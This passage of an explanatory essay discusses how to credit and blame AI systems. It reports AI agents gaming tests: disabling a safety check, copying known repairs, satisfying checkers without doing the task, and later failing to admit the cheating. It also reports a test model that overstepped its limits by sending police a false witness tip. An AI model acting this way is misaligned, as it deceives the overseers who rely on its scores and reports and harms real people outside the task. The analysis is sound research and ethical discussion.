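The leaked tasks are poor evidence for or against the system's own ability. If they were as hard as the fresh ones, the system would have solved about 18 of the 30 without the leak, so the leak added about 11 passes. Nobody can tell which 11, so it is best to leave out all 30.

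The tampering is harder to deal with, because the system might have solved some of those ten tasks honestly if the checker had been secure. Counting them as failures gives 59%, while leaving them out gives 41 of 60, or 68%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating raised it to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the right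 way to score what the model did in those attempts, but it may underestimate what the model could have done.

Luck is easier to allow for. If a system knows the answers to a share k of multiple-choice questions with four options and guesses the rest, it will score about k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 80% then means it knew about 73% of the answers. Guessing hardly matters when there are very many possible answers. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, ran security tests in which agents had to find a secret string in a computer system. The agents often tried to guess it and never succeeded.

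### Repairs the model remembered

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard measure of how well AI systems program. It consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. For each bug, a system receives a description and the code from before anyone fixed it. The system passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests, most of which came with the human fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark's projects are public and many companies train on them. OpenAI used one model to test what others had memorized, and every leading model tested could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's identification number.

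OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting with a particular name, which the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 remembered from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced a setting with that name, and added it.

Remembering is also a competence. Someone who remembers the capital of Mongolia deserves credit for it, and GPT-5.2 deserves the same kind of credit for knowing the release notes. But people used the benchmark to judge whether a model could repair faults that nobody had repaired before, and a remembered repair is no evidence of that. Most of the credit for the repair belongs to the programmer who first wrote it.

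OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name or checked for features that the task description didn't mention. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score only about 84% on the whole benchmark. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains were likely to depend increasingly on memory.

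Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. When Epoch AI runs the test, it cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the repair. These precautions can't stop a model from reproducing a repair that was in its training data. To rule that out, evaluators need unpublished tasks, which are expensive to write.

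### Passing without solving

CAISI distinguishes two ways an agent can cheat during a test. In "solution contamination", the agent finds an answer it wasn't supposed to have, for example on a website where a human competitor has explained the puzzle. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the checker without doing the task. One agent had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular security flaw, but instead flooded the server with endless random data. Another had to fix a fault that made a safety check fail, and disabled the check instead.

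In the records CAISI examined in 2025, successful cheating was fairly rare. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 succeeded on two by looking up newer code, and o4-mini, a smaller model, passed the tests on five without a real fix.

A later study by a company that makes a programming tool found far more. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark. When the company blocked access to the internet and the projects' histories, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of the company's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

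Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, and retrieval accounted for 63% of its successes, or about 55 percentage points. Yet blocking the internet lowered its score by only 14 points, to 73%. So for roughly three-quarters of the repairs it copied, the model could apparently have passed without looking them up. In Sosa's terms, it often had the competence, but its success did not manifest that competence. Some of that 73% may still come from memory, since blocking the internet only prevents lookup.

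Other evaluators measure how often agents try to cheat. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI systems for safety, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases across 25 test scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

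These rates depend heavily on the test. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult work and planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image file points to another file that contains the coordinates. An agent that notices the pointer is counted as cheating only if it tries to open the second file. Across ten kinds of task, the average cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for Grok 4.7, all higher than on Gray Swan's test. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated at creative writing but tried to in 62% of attempts at mathematical research, where it could open somebody else's claimed proof.

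Looking up a published proof is sensible when a user only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but it is cheating when she has asked the agent to prove the conjecture independently. Phan and colleagues therefore try to make clear in each task that they expect independent work. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much agents cheat. In a chess task, they cheated much less when the prompt asked them to show their ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs.

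Asking a system how it got its answer is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of the institute's security tests. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI calls any out-of-bounds shortcut "cheating", without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone, and that definition is enough for correcting a score.

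### Same model, different software

An agent's success may owe a great deal to its harness, the program that lets the language model take one step after another.

The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, documented some extreme cases. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and later apologised publicly. Another company's agent began each task by writing itself notes, and several times it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organisers removed the first company from the ranking and set the second agent's scores on those tasks to zero. They call it "cheating" only when the advantage comes from the people who submit an agent, and "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole itself.

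Honest harnesses also make a large difference. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested the same OpenAI model in two harnesses and found a gap of up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap closed when they gave the model a larger time budget for each task, so the lower score reflected a lack of time rather than an inability to solve the tasks. The model therefore deserves credit for being able to solve them, and the better harness for making it faster.

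An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by changing each in turn while keeping the other fixed. Human help can be tested in the same way. If somebody watching an agent suggests that it look in another folder, the evaluator can repeat the task without the hint. These comparisons show what difference each contribution made, but not whether a search tool or a file of notes is outside help or part of the performer.

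### When an aid belongs to the performer

The same problem arises when athletes take drugs. Sosa thinks that drugs improved the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to win, but that the improved disposition was no longer a competence. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, points out that a rule against drug-enhanced competence seems too strict for thinking, since a student who takes modafinil, a drug that improves attention, can surely still come to know things. But without any such rule, a person could get credit for a success produced entirely by a pill. Carter imagines an average student, Aaron, who takes a pill that fills his memory with advanced mathematics and greatly increases his ability. Within five minutes he has proved a famous formula about prime numbers.

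Aaron's choice to take the pill doesn't help. Carter compares him with Norman, who accepts a pill that will always give him true beliefs about where the US president is and make him forget taking it. The next day, Norman believes the president is in Boston but has no idea why. His earlier choice doesn't make the belief any more reasonable.

Carter's solution is that a performer must own the mechanism behind a success, which requires her to be in a position to reasonably regard herself as its source. Feedback in both directions is one kind of evidence for this. Norman's pill affects his beliefs, but nothing he thinks affects the pill. But someone on modafinil can watch for side effects, learn when not to trust her own thinking, and over time integrate the drug into the way she forms beliefs.

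The encrypted solutions in the Terminal-Bench case are like Norman's pill, since nothing the model does influences them. A search engine can be more like a well-understood drug, because a capable model chooses what to search for, notices when the results are irrelevant and tries again. It seems fair to treat the model and its search engine as one performer, as we did with the thermometer and its built-in fan. Carter's full condition may be too much to ask of a machine, because it also requires the performer to regard herself as a fair target for praise and blame. But the point about feedback doesn't depend on that requirement.

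Integration can't settle every case, however. An agent that searches the web for a known repair, compares several versions and adapts the best one has integrated its search tool very well, but it has still cheated if the task was to work out the repair. Even when integration helps us identify who or what performed, we need to know the purpose of the test to judge whether it was the right performance.

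### What a failure shows

A wrong answer can be as misleading about what a system knows as a right one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" know the right form, but something interfered with their using it. This use of "competence" is narrower than Sosa's and comes closest to what he calls skill.

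Psychologists have long had to separate knowledge from performance in creatures that can't explain themselves. Babies, for example, apparently know that unsupported things fall. When researchers showed them an object that seemed to float, they stared at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, as if it surprised them. So babies apparently drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

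The same method can confirm a lack of competence. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee called Nim with human children and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. Since signing doesn't require speech, his failure made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

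Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, a program that recognises images often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and a person who had to use the same list might also give some strange answers. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, in which people compare machines with an exaggerated idea of what humans can do.

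Models fail many programming benchmark tasks for reasons unrelated to competence. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In one, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

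Developers could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the test. The remedy is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Buchanan and colleagues gave the model more time, and its score rose. If the score had stayed low, the model would have been in Nim's position, with little support for the claim that it could do the tasks.

### How far a competence extends

A result of 41 out of 70 is evidence about tasks like those 70, done under similar conditions. SWE-bench Verified contains only faults from 12 projects written in Python, so a high score would not show that a model can design a new program, or repair one in a language that few people use. Evaluators should therefore say in advance what range of tasks and conditions they want to measure, including the time allowed, the tools available and how much the instructions may vary.

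Checking whether a success carries over to other tests can also expose a trick. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's models improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training, reaching a score of about 64% that would have ranked it first. If the model had become a much better programmer, one would expect a similar jump on other benchmarks, but there wasn't one. The engineers became suspicious and found that it had learned to exploit a loophole.

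In *Trust, testimony, and transmission*, Ólafsson (2025) defines a narrow AI system as one with complete competence in some field other than knowledge itself, and a general system as one with the basic skill to reflect on its own competence and judge whether it is likely to succeed. People usually use "narrow" for AI that works in one field or a few, and "general" for AI that would have human-like abilities in many. On Ólafsson's definition, a chess program would not become general by playing better chess, because it would be no better at judging whether it is likely to succeed.

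Ólafsson classes language models as narrow because they invent facts without noticing and can't tell whether their data are sound. He compares them to a hospital patient in one of Sosa's examples. On any morning, an experimenter may have removed some of the patient's mental abilities, and the patient may have no way of noticing. When his abilities are intact, he can know ordinary facts about the room, but he still lacks the higher kind of knowledge that would come from competently judging his own reliability.

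This is a strange use of "general", since a system that could do almost any job but never knew when it would fail would still count as narrow. But Ólafsson is right to separate self-assessment from breadth, and people need to know about both before they rely on a system. Self-assessment also comes in degrees, for people as well as machines. An evaluator can measure it by asking a system before each task how likely it is to succeed. If the system solves about nine in ten of the tasks it gave a 90% chance, it judges its own competence well at that level of confidence.

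It is harder to test whether a system understands *how* it succeeded. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models which had cheated showed they knew users didn't want cheating, and disavowed such strategies when asked. The models in AISI's later tests often failed to admit cheating or called it acceptable. They may not have recognised what they had done, or may have recognised it and not reported it. As in Firestone's problem, a false report doesn't show which happened.

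## Does it make sense to blame a machine?

An evaluator who catches an agent tampering with a checker will mark the attempt as a failure and tell the developers, but she doesn't have to resent the agent or think it owes her an apology. Similarly, a nurse who tapes a "faulty" label to an infusion pump finds fault with it in the sense that it performed badly and the cause lay in the pump itself. Her colleagues would understand if she also shouted at the pump for hurting her patient, but they wouldn't expect it to feel remorse.

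Moral blame goes further than finding fault. It treats the target as someone who should have known and done better, and it often comes with demands for an explanation or amends. Hardly anyone blames a pump this way except in anger. The case is less clear for an AI system that makes up its own tasks and writes in the first person.

### A false tip about a murder

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model submitted it through a website for such tips at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to make contact if this was relevant. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them.

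The model had seen nobody, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model had also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have replied. According to Anthropic's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

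The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated test, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

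It isn't obvious that the model performed badly, since it had to think up a task and carry it out, and it did both. But its testers presumably didn't want it to send invented evidence to murder detectives, and one could well call that destructive. By that standard we can fault the model, although the people who wrote the instructions left a lot unsaid.

### What moral blame requires

On most accounts, a person deserves moral blame for a harm only if she meets three conditions:

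- Control: what happened depended on her in the right way. A man whom somebody pushes into a shop window did not break it in the sense that matters.
- Knowledge: she knew what she was doing, or should have known.
- Capacity to respond to reasons: she can recognise a reason not to do something and act on it.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes a demanding form of the third condition. On his account, a responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does and either defend its conduct on principle or change it. He thinks a self-driving car fails this condition because it can't discuss the reasons for and against its actions.

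Claude Haiku 4.5 arguably had a limited kind of control over the tip. Nobody dictated the tip, and the model could have chosen a harmless task, such as counting the cases listed on the site.

Its knowledge is harder to assess. Imagine a new clerk whose trainer shows her a form and asks her to make up an example. She invents a witness and presses "send", and the form turns out to be live. Most people would partly excuse her, depending on how easily she could have found out that it was live. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic read the session record in a similar way, saying that the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company said its view might change. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page, which in a person would be an ordinary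 mistake of fact.

Whether the model would have an excuse depends on which of its limits caused the tip. If it could not distinguish a live page from a practice copy, its ignorance would excuse it, and blame would pass to the people who knew the page was live. If it could tell the difference but gave it little weight, a person in its place would be careless and have no excuse. If it could never treat a family's grief as a reason, it would be exempt from blame altogether, as a two-year-old is. Researchers could partly separate these possibilities by repeating the task with a clear notice that the page is live. If the model then stopped inventing witnesses, that would suggest it had lacked information.

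Most philosophers think that current systems fail the third condition, however much those systems know. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give an unusual reason in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that we can call something morally responsible only if it makes sense to speak of it feeling remorse, of punishing it, and of our feeling remorse for having accused it unjustly. We tell remorse from annoyance by people's faces, voices and movements, so Sparrow and Flenady ask what it could mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet was sorry.

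This argument seems to depend too much on appearances. Someone with a paralysed face can feel remorse and answer for what she did, although Sparrow and Flenady could reply that her voice and gestures still express her remorse. A robot with an expressive face and voice would be a harder case for them. They say that no amount of behaviour could show that a machine feels anything, but if that is right, its lack of a suitable face can't be the whole problem. They add that their main argument needs only the common view that machines are not full moral agents, whatever the reason for it.

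### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019) explains that Matthias was concerned with machines whose rules are not fixed during production because the machines can change them while operating. Human experts may be unable to supervise such a machine because it works too fast, has information they lack, or depends on too many variables. Supervision may also cost too much.

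Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the general argument for a responsibility gap, which goes roughly like this:

1. Only a moral agent can be responsible for a harm, and only if it had control over the outcome and could foresee it.
2. The machine is not a moral agent.
3. Because the machine acts with some independence, no human had enough control or foresight.
4. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be.

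Robert Sparrow had earlier applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons. As Nyholm summarises it, the programmers can't fully predict what the weapon will do, the commander's orders don't fully determine its choice of target, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. If it killed civilians, there would be a reason against blaming each of the three.

John Danaher described a related "retribution gap", in which people harmed by a robot may badly want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Compensation might not satisfy them. A widow could receive a fair payment from an insurer and still feel that nobody had been held responsible for her husband's death.

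The third step of the argument is the most doubtful, because it leaves open how much detail a person must foresee about a harm. A builder who throws bricks off a scaffold without looking can know that he may hit somebody, even if he can't know whom. Similarly, the people testing Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't have predicted that it would write to the Philadelphia police, but they could have predicted that a model inventing tasks on random live pages would sooner or later send someone a form full of made-up statements. Their list of forbidden actions suggests they had already thought about unwanted effects on real websites. So the false tip doesn't look like a responsibility gap, even if the model is exempt from blame.

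A better candidate would be a harm that remained after everyone had taken proper care. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system for a year, trains its doctors to question the results, and still loses a patient to a kind of error nobody had ever seen. Stopping the system might not have been sensible either, if it saved far more patients than it harmed. According to de Jong, Matthias's gap arises partly because people sometimes can't realistically stop using learning machines.

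### Partners or tools?

Nyholm thinks philosophers see too many responsibility gaps because they imagine robots acting alone. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and adjusts to what its sensors detect, so he counts it as a kind of agent. But its passenger chose the destination, its makers chose how it drives, and somebody can stop it or change its software. He calls this supervised agency and regards it as part of a collaboration in which humans are in charge.

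He explains the idea with examples about children. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are doing the job together, although she does most of the work. If an adult plans a bank robbery and the child carries the gun and again does most of the work, we would hold the adult responsible.

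If Nyholm is right, we should ask which humans are most responsible for a robot's action, rather than whether any human is. He offers questions to help decide this, and the table applies them to the false tip and to a self-driving car bought for private use. The answers about the tip assume that Anthropic's own staff ran the test.

| Question | The false tip | A privately owned self-driving car |
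|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the system? | The people running the test | The owner on the road, and the maker through updates |
| Who can start or stop it? | The people running the test | The owner |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | Those of its trainers and of whoever wrote the instructions | The owner's about where to go, the maker's about how to drive |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The people running the test, who could read its records | The owner for this trip, the maker for thousands of trips |
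| Who understands roughly how it works? | Mainly its trainers | Mainly the maker |

The answers about the tip all point to people at one company, but the answers about the car are split, which de Jong argues is a problem for Nyholm's approach. The owner collaborates with the car to get to the shops, and the maker collaborates with it to provide a service, but the owner and the maker aren't working as a team. If the car crashes, we may have identified everyone who matters and still not know how to divide the responsibility. Several unconnected firms may also have written parts of the software. Her objection is fair, but not knowing how to divide responsibility doesn't mean there is none.

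Supervision can also be mainly nominal. In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla insisted that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Google had accepted some of the responsibility a few months earlier, when one of its self-driving cars ran into a bus. Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the person in the car responsible if that person actively supervises the driving and would take over when needed. But calling a passenger a supervisor doesn't make him an effective one, particularly if the car gives no sign that anything is wrong.

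The people testing Claude Haiku 4.5 could have stopped it, but nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. Nyholm allows that genuine gaps could appear if humans lost control of a robot. The testers still had control, even if the model was acting without supervision, and people can be blamed for failing to use the control they have.

Köhler accepts that current AI systems have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with us. When two friends go for a walk together, each intends that the two of them walk, and they fit their plans to each other. A passenger in a self-driving car intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach the address she gave it. Neither needs to intend that they make the journey together.

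Köhler thinks we should treat such systems as instruments instead. Some instruments are already agents, such as horses that carry riders and dogs that search luggage for drugs, and we know how to assign responsibility for them. A police dog's trainer must prepare it well enough for the job, reduce the risks and warn the handler about those that remain. The handler must keep it away from bystanders and not use it for work it can't do safely. Anyone who breaks these rules is responsible if the dog bites somebody. Köhler argues that stricter rules should apply to AI, because designers have more control over what they build than breeders have over dogs.

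On his view, Anthropic was both trainer and handler when its model sent the tip. As trainer, it produced a model disposed to make up a witness statement when it needed an example. As handler, it released the model on strangers' websites without telling it to leave their forms alone. If different companies had filled these roles, the testers could have complained that the developer never warned them about the disposition, and the developer could have replied that nobody should test an unfamiliar system on live pages.

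Whether we treat a machine as a partner or a tool makes little difference to who deserves blame. Neither philosopher blames the machine, and Köhler points out that Nyholm's questions are the ones we would ask about an instrument. Köhler's account needs fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require a car to take part in a joint project. It also gives a clearer answer to the worry that we can't predict what machines will do. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but this doesn't matter because the moves can't hurt anyone. Someone who sends an armed robot into battle knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is reckless, and so more open to blame.

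Some harms will occur even when everyone follows the rules. Köhler says if the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, we should call the result an accident. Nobody is responsible when a well-trained dog with a careful handler unexpectedly bites, and we don't usually say this reveals a gap in our ideas about responsibility. The hospital's unforeseen error could be an accident of the same kind. The widow in Danaher's example may still want someone to be punished, but that doesn't prove anyone deserves it.

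AI differs from dogs in how many times it is used. If a system causes serious harm once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, its developer should expect about a thousand serious harms. Each may be an accident to the user, who faced a tiny risk, but the developer knew there would be many, even if it could not predict where. Köhler's own standards depend on the size of the risk and the gravity of the harm, so they may require the developer to take precautions that would be excessive for the owner of a single dog.

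### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that we may have reason to blame a machine even if it doesn't deserve blame, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. They ask what valuable functions blame serves when we direct it at people, and whether it could still serve them if we directed it at AI systems. If it could serve enough of them, they say, we have *some* reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They limit the claim to systems with something like beliefs and goals, which they think many existing systems have.

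**Retribution.** Some people value blame because it gives the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that there is anything good about harming the guilty. They also doubt that blame can harm a machine. Blame doesn't seem to cause current AI systems pain, and there is no obvious reason to think that it frustrates their desires. Blaming Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore give the victim's family no retribution.

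Blame often makes people act better in future. It could also improve a machine's behaviour, either because a human supervisor reads users' complaints and adjusts the system or because the system learns directly from the blame it receives. Altehenger and Menges suggest that machines may even learn better than people do, because they need not make excuses or suffer from weakness of will.

This seems too hopeful about weakness of will. METR found that models which had cheated would disavow cheating when asked, which seems much like a person breaking her own resolutions. Blame may also be unnecessary for changing a model's behaviour, since a model can learn from a correction whether or not the person who wrote it was angry. Anthropic ended the test before the police knew about the tip, so an ordinary fault report was enough. It later said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less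 likely.

Blame can start a conversation. When we blame a friend for a cruel joke, she can explain herself, learn how we saw it, and ask us to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges thought that current AI systems couldn't take part in such a conversation because the systems couldn't explain how they reached their decisions. Language models do produce explanations and even apologies when asked, but the tests of cheating in the previous section suggest that we shouldn't rely on what they say about their own conduct.

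Their better argument is that blame doesn't require the wrongdoer to take part. We still discuss what American slaveholders did, although none of them can answer, because doing so helps us understand our own values. We could discuss a self-driving car that puts speed before pedestrians' safety for the same reason. That is true, but we can have that discussion without blaming the car. People can also learn about road safety by discussing whether the manufacturer should have sold it.

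Blame can be a protest that someone did not deserve to be treated in a certain way. People can protest against a dictator who will never hear them, so Altehenger and Menges think pedestrians can protest against the priorities of a self-driving car that puts its passenger's convenience above their safety, even if the car can't understand. Unlike a falling rock, the car does have priorities. But a dictator could have recognised that his victims deserved better, and the car probably could not. Pedestrians may really be protesting against somebody's decision to put such a car on the road.

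**Signalling.** Someone who objects to a racist joke shows the victim and any bystanders where she stands. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner could do the same by objecting aloud, whether or not the robot understood her. This is the most convincing of the functions because the message is meant for the other people in the room.

The police statement about the false tip was both a protest and a signal. The police wrote of "real victims, grieving families" and of investigators trying to find answers, but they demanded that *technology companies* take steps to prevent such submissions. They stood up for the families as clearly by criticising the company as they could have by criticising the model, and the company was able to respond.

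**Managing relationships.** The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes blame as a change in how we relate to someone who has damaged a relationship. Altehenger and Menges use the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* as an example. If he became careless about planning the staff's duties, his employer might give the job to somebody else. Similarly, if an AI system did the planning well for a long time but then started to neglect it to search the internet for bargains, its users would stop relying on it and look for another. We also withdraw trust from ferry companies and charities, so the other party in such a relationship doesn't have to be an individual human being.

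It is hard to see why this should count as moral blame. A family that replaces an unreliable thermostat also stops relying on it, but they blame it at most for working badly. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the thermostat is not enough of an agent, but several of the functions they attribute to blame hardly depend on what the target is like. A diner could signal her values just as well by objecting to a cigarette machine that charged black customers more. If that gives her a reason to blame the machine, the argument applies to far more than AI. If it doesn't, serving a function isn't enough to justify blame, and we still need to know whether the target can deserve it.

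Altehenger and Menges have a good reply to the complaint that blaming an undeserving machine is unfair. Blaming an innocent person is wrong partly because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt a machine, this objection doesn't apply. The blame could still be mistaken, as it would be if we blamed a dead man for a crime he didn't commit. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is *fully* appropriate only when its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether future AI systems could be.

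Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that we can hold machines responsible in some senses but not in others. Altehenger and Menges report two of his proposals. Learning systems might change their behaviour in response to blame, and designers could build "technologically answerable" systems that can tell users why they behaved as they did. Both seem possible, and a hospital would have good reason to prefer a diagnostic system that could explain and correct its errors. But we expect a person who has done wrong not only to explain herself, but also to accept that her reasons may not be good enough and to face the consequences. On a view like Tigard's, Anthropic could hold Claude Haiku 4.5 responsible by examining its reasons and retraining it, but the victim's family could not get from the model what they would want from a human liar.

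### Nobody behind the words

The tip was a particular kind of harmful act because it was presented as testimony. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't testify either, so a responsibility gap also creates a "testimony gap".

Their argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action by which the speaker takes on commitments. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and must defend the claim if challenged. She should also act on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that she ought to leave, hasn't really made the claim. If making a claim means accepting responsibility for it, only something that can be responsible can make one.

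Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. We can learn from the squawk, as we can from a thermometer, but only because we know that squawks and red things go together. Sparrow and Flenady say the same of AI outputs. A person has to vouch for an output before anyone can rely on it as testimony. If the machine is wrong, that person can offer "the machine said so" as an explanation, but still has to justify having trusted it.

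Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that machines' assertions in themselves give us no reason to believe anything. A traveller who finds a thermometer in an empty hut, and sees its reading fall as the stove goes out, has some reason to trust it even if she never learns who made it. They would say she has taken responsibility for trusting it. That may be right, but her evidence is the thermometer's behaviour. The testimony gap matters most when people can't check an answer and have no record of how reliable its source is.

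A stranger's tip is useful to detectives because it is supposed to come from a witness they can question, who may get into trouble for lying. No witness had made the statement about seeing someone near the street, and Anthropic certainly did not vouch for it. Even if the killer had walked down that street, the tip would not have been evidence of it. The police objected for this reason, complaining, as Search Engine Journal reports, that an AI system had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

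On this view, we shouldn't call the model a liar, because it asserted nothing. The people who ran the test didn't lie either, since they never meant the police to believe the tip. But they let a machine send out something that looked like testimony, where readers would assume a person had vouched for it. Requiring a label on everything the model submitted would have removed much of the wrong, even if the model had gone on inventing witnesses.

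### Does blaming the machine shield its makers?

The most common worry about blaming machines is that it will distract people from the designers and companies who deserve the blame. Altehenger and Menges take this seriously and make three replies:

- They claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems. If doing so would help a guilty company to escape, we may have a stronger reason to blame only the company.
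- Sometimes no human is blameworthy, so there is nobody to shield.
- Sometimes a direct response to the machine is worth making even though a human is to blame. The diner who objects to the racist robot may need to show solidarity straight away, when the designers are nowhere near.

A practical weakness of the second reply is that people rarely know at the start that no human is to blame, and they may stop looking once they have blamed the machine. In July, anyone who saw only the tip would have known nothing about the test, its instructions or the failure to notice what had happened. These facts came out because Anthropic examined its own records and described them. A company that expected the public to be content with blaming the model would have less reason to do so.

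The third reply is stronger, because people can blame the robot without blaming the restaurant any less. The diner can object to the robot at the table, complain to the manager on her way out and write to the manufacturer that evening. Public anger at an AI system can also give an investigator a place to start. If many people blame the system itself, the company may not have made clear who was supervising it. Experiments can test whether people in fact blame humans less when they blame a machine.

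The wording of a company's explanation can also move blame towards the machine. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Describing the behaviour as a disposition of the model is useful to engineers who want to train it away. But "persistence" doesn't fit the false tip very well, since the model was not restricted from submitting forms. The company's statement that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" is a better explanation of the tip, and it concerns what people did.

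Blame for the tip should therefore go mainly to those who planned and ran the test. They chose live pages, left forms out of the prohibitions, and had no check that would catch a false submission within days. The developers who trained the model share the blame if they knew, or should have known, that it tended to make up such statements. People can disagree about how severe the blame should be. The harm was slight only because the tip went to spam, and the testers were just as careless as they would have been if detectives had spent a week looking for the witness.

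## How do people and the law divide credit and blame between machines and humans?

The Philadelphia police criticized technology companies, not the model, over the false murder tip. Other people are more willing to blame a machine. Psychologists have used hypothetical cases to measure how much people blame machines. Courts and legislatures have had to decide who pays in real cases.

### The robot that polluted the groundwater

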